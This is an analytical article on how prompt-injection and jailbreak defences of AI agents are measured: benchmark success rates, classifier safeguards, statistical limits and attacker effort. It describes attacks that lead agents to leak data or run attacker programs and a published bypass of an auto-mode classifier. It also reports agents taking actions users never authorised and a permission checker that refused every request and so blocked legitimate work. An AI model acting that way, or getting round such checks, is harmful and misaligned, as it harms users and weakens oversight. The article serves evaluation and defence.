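In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the 2.0% rate for its own Claude Opus 5. The figures come from the Opus 5 system card, the report on abilities and safety that Anthropic publishes with each new model.

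By early September both companies had results on a larger version of the same test. Opus 5's rate was now 4.8%, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The multiple between them had fallen from 10 in July to 5.6, although the model names were the same.

The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. A dash means the model does not appear in that comparison.

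| Model | July, 1,130 attacks | September, about 1,800 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest model from each company in the table, differ by a factor of 8.5. Anthropic has since announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

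### The Gray Swan benchmark

All these figures come from a benchmark built by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The July version has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls software tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

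People wrote the original attacks in public competitions against leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. To score a new model, it runs these attacks and estimates the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios. The attack set is therefore static, although the competitors were adapting their attacks when they wrote them.

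Anthropic adopted the benchmark to replace an older one from Gray Swan, called Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. A harder test raises the baseline attack success rate enough to show an improvement, but readers then can't multiply the gain in one year's card by the gain in the next to get the total, because the two gains apply to different attacks.

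The companies' models also ran under different conditions. In July, Gray Swan's attacks were run against Claude without its additional safeguards, and against rival models on their public services, which may have had safeguards. If this difference affected the tenfold figure, it probably made it too small. In September, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, while the Claude models still ran without any protection specific to prompt injection.

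### Whether the attacks suit every model equally

A fair multiple needs equally strong attacks on both systems, and a list of saved attacks cannot guarantee that. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because entrants tailored their attacks to those models. The July card marks the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason. In September Anthropic left out every targeted model, which allowed it to use nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

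That removes the most obvious unfairness, but perhaps not all of it. An attack that worked on several older models will probably work best on new models that resemble them. A model trained very differently may resist every attack on the list but have other weaknesses that no entrant was looking for. The cards don't show whether this favours Claude or GPT models in the comparison.

The multiple depends on the choice of scenarios. If the 28 original scenarios kept their July rates and every scenario counts equally, the nine new ones must have had average rates of about 13.5% for Opus 5 and 49% for GPT-5.6 Sol, only a 3.6-fold difference. This calculation is rough because Gray Swan may also have added attacks to the old scenarios, and OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

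With only 28 scenarios, a single one can decide the result. An average of 2.0% could come from one scenario where the attacker succeeds 56% of the time and 27 where the attacker always fails. The results for Fable 5.1 are also uneven. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company whose agents only call tools would learn little from the overall figure of 1.0%.

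In a live competition, people can adapt their attacks to each model instead of reusing old ones. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes the published competition on which the benchmark builds, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, a 17-fold difference. But, as in the 2025 competition, rates that count attempts also depend on who attacked which model.

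### From one attempt to many

The tenfold figure applies to 15 attempts. On a single attempt, the July rates were 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% for Opus 5, a ratio of about 16, or anything from 12 to 21 once rounding is taken into account. To see why the ratio changes, it helps to start with the simplest model of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

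1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, provide a test of the formula.

| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
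| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The prediction is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at 100. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios, and never succeeds in the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after 100. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker would have succeeded in almost every scenario where success is possible.

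The two numbers in that example were chosen to fit three results, so they don't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Attacks on some of them might succeed after 1,000 attempts, or with a better attacker. But whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, the average chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. An attacker who learns from each failure could have the opposite effect.

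Opus 5's results on computer use show the same effect in an extreme form. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. With the model's extended thinking on, 0.54% succeeded, or about 15, all in one scenario. The formula would have predicted at least one success in nine of the 14 scenarios.

### How a multiple shrinks as attempts accumulate

Suppose a defence cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1% in every scenario. As the attacker keeps trying, the tenfold reduction in the chance of at least one success gradually disappears.

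| Attempts | Without defence | With defence | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.8 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

Real defences lose much of their multiple in this way. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, only a 1.4-fold reduction. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the safeguards made a difference of only three scenarios at 200 attempts, which could easily be chance.

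The July card allows the same comparison for newer models. Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes in the table are classifiers that check what a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it. All figures are for models with extended thinking on.

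| Change | Setting | Share of attempts | Fold reduction | Scenarios beaten | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Coding | 7.03% → 0.56% | 13 | 23 → 13 of 40 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Computer use | 7.14% → 0.54% | 13 | 7 → 1 of 14 | 7 |
| Probes added to Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% → 2.09% | 3.4 | 23 → 15 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Probes added to Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% → 5.11% | 1.4 | 7 → 8 of 14 | 0.9 |

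Per attempt, attacks succeeded thirteen times less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 in both coding and computer use. A persistent attacker would notice the difference far more in computer use, where Opus 5 stopped every attack in most of the scenarios in which Opus 4.8 had failed. In coding, attacks still succeeded in many of the scenarios, but took more attempts. The multiple holds over repeated attempts if the defence blocks all attacks in whole scenarios, but shrinks if it only makes each attempt less likely to work.

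The number of attempts an evaluator should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes gets one try at each, so the single-attempt rate applies. An attacker who wants a particular company's data can send a new version every day until somebody notices. Anthropic calls its 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they are attacking and each repeated attempt increases the chance of detection.

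### Coding and browsing

The setting can change a multiple by a factor of a hundred. These are Anthropic's July figures for Opus 4.8, by share of attempts.

| Setting | Extended thinking | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | On | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4 |
| Coding | Off | 17.44% | 4.11% | 4.2 |
| Browser | On | 31.5% | 0.08% | about 400 |
| Browser | Off | 17.8% | 0.08% | about 230 |

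Thinking made the model safer in coding and less safe in the browser, so a claim needs to specify that setting as well.

The browser multiples are very large for several reasons, including differences in the safeguards and the attacks. In coding, Anthropic added only the probes, but in the browser it used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. (In Claude Code, none of 720 attempts succeeded against automatic approval of this kind.) Each browser scenario faced ten attempts using attacks from professional testers, while each coding scenario faced 200 automated attempts.

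The 0.08% rate also rests on a single success in 1,290 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the multiple with thinking on would run from about 70 to many thousands. Attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in one with them, an 81-fold reduction. Claude Cowork, the application in the test, always runs the probes, so nobody can buy the version used as the baseline. Anthropic switched the probes off to measure the model by itself.

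In its September card, Anthropic says that testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, they probably suited Opus 4.8, the next version, better than Opus 5. The 8.5-fold reduction between those two models, from 31.5% to 3.70%, may therefore overstate how much better Opus 5 would resist attacks developed against it from scratch.

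### Splitting an improvement between the model and its safeguards

Anthropic has also compared a later version of its browser extension with the launch version. An internal attacker, which tries and combines many known techniques, succeeded 10.7% of the time against the launch version and 1.4% against the later one, a 7.6-fold reduction. Anthropic had changed both the model and the safeguards between the two versions, so these two rates alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

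A third measurement, of the new model with the old safeguards, would separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. If 3% of attacks succeeded in that test, for example, the model would account for a 3.6-fold reduction and the safeguards for a further 2.1-fold, or about 7.6-fold together. The model and the safeguards might also affect each other, so it would be best to test all four combinations of old and new.

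The July card has all four for coding, with thinking on:

| | Without probes | With probes | Fold reduction from probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.1 |
| Fold reduction from the new model | 13 | 12 | |

The success rate falls 39-fold from the top left to the bottom right. The new model reduces it by a factor of 12 or 13 and the probes by a factor of about 3, regardless of which is applied first. On a logarithmic scale, the model accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

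In percentage points, however, each change's share of the benefit depends on which comes first. The total fall is 6.85 points. The new model accounts for 6.47 of them (94%) if it comes first, but 1.91 (28%) if it comes after the probes, which then account for 4.94. The first change removes most of the successful attacks, leaving few for the second to remove. A multiple is therefore better for dividing the benefit between the two changes, though percentage points are usually better for describing its size.

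In the browser, by contrast, almost all the protection comes from auto mode. Without safeguards, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate 8.5-fold. With auto mode on, attacks succeeded once against one model and never against the other in 1,290 attempts, which is too small a difference to show which is safer. The test therefore shows no measurable benefit from upgrading for a customer who already uses auto mode.

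### When another model answers

Between July and September, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, although the tests used the same number of scenarios and attempts and apparently the same attacker. The rise was probably caused by Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, which guards against a different threat and passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, a model that is much easier to attack. By September the company required outside testers to leave this filter on, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

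For Fable 5.1, the share was 95% and the success rate was 9.26%. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%. The filter had also classified those requests as harmless, so they may have contained weaker attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

The July figure is for Opus 5 as a model, and the September figure is for something closer to the system that customers use. The improvement over the July rate for Opus 4.8 is thirteenfold using the July figure for Opus 5 and only 2.6-fold using the September one.

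Gray Swan also found that its earlier "without thinking" runs of the Claude 5 models had mistakenly allowed them to think. With the correct setting, Opus 5's rate in computer use was 3.57%, not 0.39%. Opus 4.8's rate was 6.21%, so the improvement falls from 16-fold to 1.7-fold, although the filter's use of an older model may account for a little of that drop.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

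Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic tested it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without probes, the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

| Model, with thinking on | Older attacker, without → with probes | Fold reduction | Stronger attacker, without → with probes | Fold reduction |
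|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 4.5 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 4.4 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 6.9 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 5.0 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 4.0 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% → 0.09% | 3.3 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 1.2 |

The probes' multiple changed little on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 but nearly disappeared on Sonnet 5. Even where it changed little, the multiple didn't reflect how much the attack success rate with probes rose. On Opus 5, that rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, a 47-fold increase, while the multiple fell only from 6.9 to 5.0.

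Opus 5 was 3.6 times as robust as Fable 5 against the older attacker but slightly less robust against the stronger one. The probes did not reduce the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded against Opus 5, which was all 40 with or without them.

Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios. This is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast. The older attacker had also trained on those scenarios, so the rise from 2.68% reflects a better attacker rather than extra access. Anthropic intends to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

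### How OpenAI and Google report their results

OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that a model resists. In its internal test of indirect prompt injections, that share rose by less than four percentage points, from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The attack success rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it fell only 3.2-fold between the same two models, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

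The difference in the number of attempts explains little of the gap, unless the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. The internal figures are averages per query, while the Gray Swan figures allow 15 attempts. If those attempts are independent, the Gray Swan rates of 27.0% and 8.5% correspond to about 2.1% and 0.59% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction.

The attacks themselves are a better explanation. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both in training and in the internal test, so Astra's training probably included similar attacks. The Gray Swan attacks came from people outside the company, so the 3.2-fold figure is the better guide for someone who expects unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI avoids part of this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data. It also plots results for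 more persistent jailbreakers against the number of attempts, which would be just as useful for prompt injection.

A claim about attack success rates also needs to name the specific model, not just its family. Cross (2026) reported in October, in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, that GPT-6 Sol, which belongs to the same family as Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. Its failure rate of 2.87% is almost 14 times Astra's and, assuming the test was the same, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of only 1.3. Both GPT-6 models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so a buyer who looked only at that number would see no difference between them.

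Google's models are harder to rank because relative improvements like those in its Gemini 3 card can't be compared with another company's success rate. The 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Anthropic's card, where it was the lowest rate for any model from another company. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that its attacks are the strongest. If this is correct, the model's attack success rate is zero on every other benchmark that includes it, so none of them can be used to calculate an exact multiple.

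## Claude Code's automatic approval: no successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, normally asks users to approve each action that might do harm. In auto mode, a classifier instead allows safe actions and blocks dangerous ones.

Anthropic made this mode the default on most plans in August 2026 and published a test it had commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times against each system. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The table also shows results without an approval step and results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

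| System | Who approves actions | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| The same three models | Nobody | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | OpenAI's automatic reviewer | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Nobody | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The attacks were a static set that their developers had tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted to auto mode. Both products used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, without the protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

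### What a zero can support

By the rule of three, 720 attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, so the test amounts to only 72 independent attempts and the upper limit rises to 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

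If attacks always succeeded against auto mode in 4% of all possible scenarios, a random sample of 72 scenarios would still include none of those about 5% of the time.

The truth probably lies between the two extremes. A standard formula gives the number of independent attempts that the test is worth:

effective attempts = 720 ÷ (1 + 9*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%. The Claude results can't be used to estimate *r* because every attempt failed. The Codex results could help if broken down by scenario, since the 42 successes might come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

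*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and recommends accounting for related questions when calculating the error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the calculated error three times as large.

The 0.4% limit applies to further runs of the same 72 scenarios, but for new scenarios the limit should be closer to 4%. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower that limit much, because they all faced the same scenarios.

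*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, shows how to report a zero. One defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper reports both the zero and an upper limit of 1.58%. Its formula is slightly more conservative than the rule of three, which gives 1.25%. The rate without a defence was 82.5%, so the reduction is at least 52-fold if the scenarios are independent.

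### Putting an interval around a multiple

If *a* of *m* attempts succeed without the defence and *b* of *n* succeed with it, a standard formula gives a 95% interval for the fold reduction, provided *a* and *b* are both above zero.

lower limit = fold reduction ÷ e^(1.96*s*)

upper limit = fold reduction × e^(1.96*s*)

*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate from 137 in 720 to 42 in 720, a 3.3-fold reduction. If the attempts are independent, *s* is about 0.17 and the interval is 2.3 to 4.5. If each system's 720 attempts carry only as much information as 72 independent ones, the interval widens to 1.1 to 9.3. Miller recommends comparing two systems question by question when they have faced the same questions. Doing so here would probably narrow the interval, but it requires the results for each scenario as well as the two overall rates.

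The formula fails when *b* is zero, because it contains 1/*b*. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, observe that, oddly, this can lead medical researchers to treat a fall from 10% to 1% as strong evidence for a treatment, but to conclude that they can't say anything about a fall from 10% to zero. They recommend reporting a one-sided limit, which for a fold reduction is the smallest value compatible with the data.

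The choice of method matters in small samples. In one example, 10 of 100 patients have a bad outcome without treatment and none of 100 with it. One method gives a reduction of at least 3.2-fold, while another gives at least 1.3-fold.

Dividing the baseline rate by the upper limit on Claude's rate gives a simple lower limit on the multiple. The attack success rate for Codex with its reviewer was at least 14 times the rate for Claude in auto mode if all 720 attempts are independent, but perhaps only 1.4 times if the 72 scenarios are the true sample. Both figures ignore the error in Codex's own rate.

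This comparison combines the effect of the model with that of the approval system. To isolate the effect of auto mode, the baseline must be the same Claude models without it, and those resisted all but about two of 2,160 attacks. Even if all 2,160 attempts with auto mode were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.14%, which is higher than the baseline of 0.09%. The test therefore can't show that auto mode stopped any attacks, although Anthropic presented the comparison as an illustration of the power of layered defences.

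Tests of the classifier alone are more informative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the 95% interval for the 17% figure is about 9% to 30%.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, later attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, a 1.7-fold reduction. Those figures include the attacks Apollo had shared. Among attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it fell to roughly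 8%, a 1.5-fold reduction.

An attack subtle enough to fool the model may also be more likely to fool the classifier, so multiplying the two layers' failure rates may understate how often attacks succeed. If the layers fail independently, with 0.09% of attacks fooling the model and the classifier missing 7%, about one attack in 15,000 succeeds. Confirming such a low rate directly would take about 46,000 independent attempts without a success.

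### How many attempts a large multiple needs

The rule of three also gives the size of test needed to support a claimed multiple, assuming no attack succeeds against the defended system:

attempts needed = 3 × claimed fold reduction ÷ baseline rate

| Baseline rate | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
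| 0.1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

A thousandfold reduction from 50% leaves a success rate of 0.05%. Demonstrating a rate that low requires about 6,000 independent attempts with no successes, or about 9,500 if one succeeds. Running 600 scenarios ten times each would not be enough if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result.

A defence that reduces the rate exactly a thousandfold would usually fail such a test. Starting from 50%, it would allow an average of three successes in 6,000 attempts, and would have only a 5% chance of allowing none. To have a 90% chance of allowing none, a defence would have to reduce the rate about 28,000-fold. A developer who wants to show a thousandfold reduction therefore needs either a defence that does much better than that or a much larger test.

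Stronger attacks let a test use fewer attempts, because they raise the baseline success rate. When the baseline is near 0.1%, as it is for Claude without auto mode, it takes 30,000 attempts with no successes to support even a claim of a tenfold reduction. If the attacks succeeded against the unprotected model half the time, 60 such attempts would be enough.

### When the filter and the judge look for the same thing

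In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output filter was the only defence that leaked nothing, and it faced many more attacks than auto mode did. The researchers came from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security tests. Their paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, but it describes three runs of 5,000 for each of the two configurations with the filter, which makes 30,000.

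Each run was a single search in which later attacks built on earlier ones, so the 15,000 attempts were far from independent. Zero successes would give an upper limit of 0.02% on the success rate only if they were independent.

A more basic problem is that the filter blocked any response containing text from the secret instructions, and the judge counted a leak only if the response contained such text. A reworded or encoded leak would have passed the filter, but the judge would not have counted it, so a result of zero was close to guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that both checks miss such leaks and suggest adding a judge that evaluates meaning.

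They also measured what the filter added to a system that already had all the other defences. Of 5,000 attacks without the filter, 23 leaked something, and none of 5,000 did with it. If the attempts are independent, that supports a reduction of at least about eightfold. But none of the 23 leaks scored high enough to include an actual secret, so the test can't show whether the filter reduces the most serious kind of leak.

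The filter is still useful because it reliably stops a model from repeating a known password word for word, regardless of how an attacker has manipulated the model. Auto mode has a harder task because it must determine whether an action is dangerous and whether the user wanted it, which can't be done by checking a list of forbidden text.

### The attack that succeeded three weeks later

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Its three versions succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The 95% interval is about 15% to 95% for 3 successes in 5 runs, and about 28% to 99% for 4 in 5. The runs are too few to show which version works best, but they rule out a success rate near zero for this attack.

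Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. By his account, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

Both results can be true because they describe different attacks. Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios tuned against an older model, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked on the current model with auto mode switched on. If Trajectory Labs had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked two-thirds of the time, the overall success rate would have been about 0.9%. That is above the 0.4% limit from 720 independent attempts, but well below the 4% limit from 72 scenarios. An attacker who knows about this attack can use it every time, so the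 average understates the risk from that attacker.

The attack may also fall outside what the first test measured. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that it was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Under a strict definition, Anthropic's count of zero successful prompt injections is therefore still correct. But the user's computer did run an attacker's program, and someone deciding whether to trust auto mode needs a test that counts this outcome however it happens.

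Willison also writes that in a few runs Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An attack success rate would not record that kind of failure separately. He and Rehberger recommend running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach.

### Comparing auto mode with human approval

Most users' alternative to auto mode was approving actions themselves, so human approval is a reasonable baseline, although its quality varies greatly.

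The strongest evidence for auto mode is the study of 1,053 paid testers, in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, a 7.8-fold reduction (95% interval about 6.6 to 9.3). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless.

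People did much better in another setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant in a short online exercise representing one day's tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these, over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. If auto mode had missed 11% of the same actions, it would have reduced misses 3.7-fold instead of 7.8-fold.

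Even within Yan's study, the human baseline depended heavily on the action. Among participants who reviewed each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. In another group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and people blocked them 53.9% of the time, so the remaining approvals were human errors.

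Developers don't always examine what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. In Anthropic's data, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off, so the relevant baseline for those users is no check at all.

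Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting data from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, a 2.6-fold difference.

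Users in these sessions were not randomly assigned to auto mode. It was not yet the default, so those who used it had chosen it and may have been more experienced or had different kinds of work. The bias could also go the other way, since auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give Claude more opportunities to cause harm.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The uncertainty also depends on how many sessions are flagged. With 1,000 in each mode, the 95% interval for the 2.6-fold difference would be about 1.7 to 4.2, but with 200 in each it would be about 0.9 to 7.4, which includes 1,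 or no difference.

The 2.6-fold figure is also weak evidence about attacks. It covers harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, whatever the cause, including cases where Claude deletes the wrong database with no attacker involved. The figure is evidence about accidents in everyday use, so quoting it as a reduction in successful prompt injections would be misleading.

An independent test shows how hard such accidents are to catch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on ordinary tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as a request to delete old files that didn't say whose. Claude Code's automatic check approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Alibaba's Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). Codex's check therefore approved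 such actions at 1.7 times the rate of Claude Code's. But Claude Code had also proposed far fewer of them, so 13 of its 128 tasks ended with an unauthorised change, compared with 54 for Codex, a 4.2-fold difference.

Most of the mistakes occurred because the checks had not been given the relevant limits. When Yang and colleagues added those limits to the requests, Claude Code's check approved 8% of the actions that depended on them, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test. The researchers also included prompt injections in their tests, but none led an agent to propose an unauthorised action, so the checks had no successful injections to catch.

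Claude Code's check missed 10 actions in 24 with its original model and one with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, an apparent tenfold improvement. However, Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a decision to block. In the prompt injection tasks, the check blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

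## Measuring a defence by the attacker's time and money

An average success rate doesn't show how long someone like Rehberger needs to find one working attack, or how much the search costs. Two organisations have tried to measure these directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the hours its experts need, and FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the cost in dollars.

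In the simplest case, each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and an attacker needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, so a tenfold reduction in the success rate means ten times as many attempts. Anthropic's 2025 reduction from 86% to 4.4% would raise the average from 1.2 attempts to about 23, which is still very little work. But real attackers learn from their failures, and inventing an attack usually takes much longer than trying it. Measures of time and money can include the work of learning and inventing.

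### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

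A count of broken systems would show no improvement, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The two jailbreaks in this comparison also worked about equally well. The attacker's effort is most useful as a measure when every system eventually fails, because it can still distinguish between them.

The evidence for the multiple is thin, however, because it comes from one search per model. If search times vary as much as the waiting times between random events, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. That is probably too pessimistic, because the tester already knew the attack that beat the earlier model and would have needed about ten minutes each time. Treating the ten minutes as exact raises the lower end to about 11.

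The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the earlier model by finding and applying a publicly known attack, which somebody else had already spent time inventing, whereas the later model required the expert to develop a new one. This change is a gain for the defender, but if somebody published the new jailbreak before the developer fixed it, the time needed to break the later model could also fall to minutes.

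The 40-fold figure could also be biased in the opposite direction, understating how much harder the model had become to break, if the expert had better tools for the later search. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

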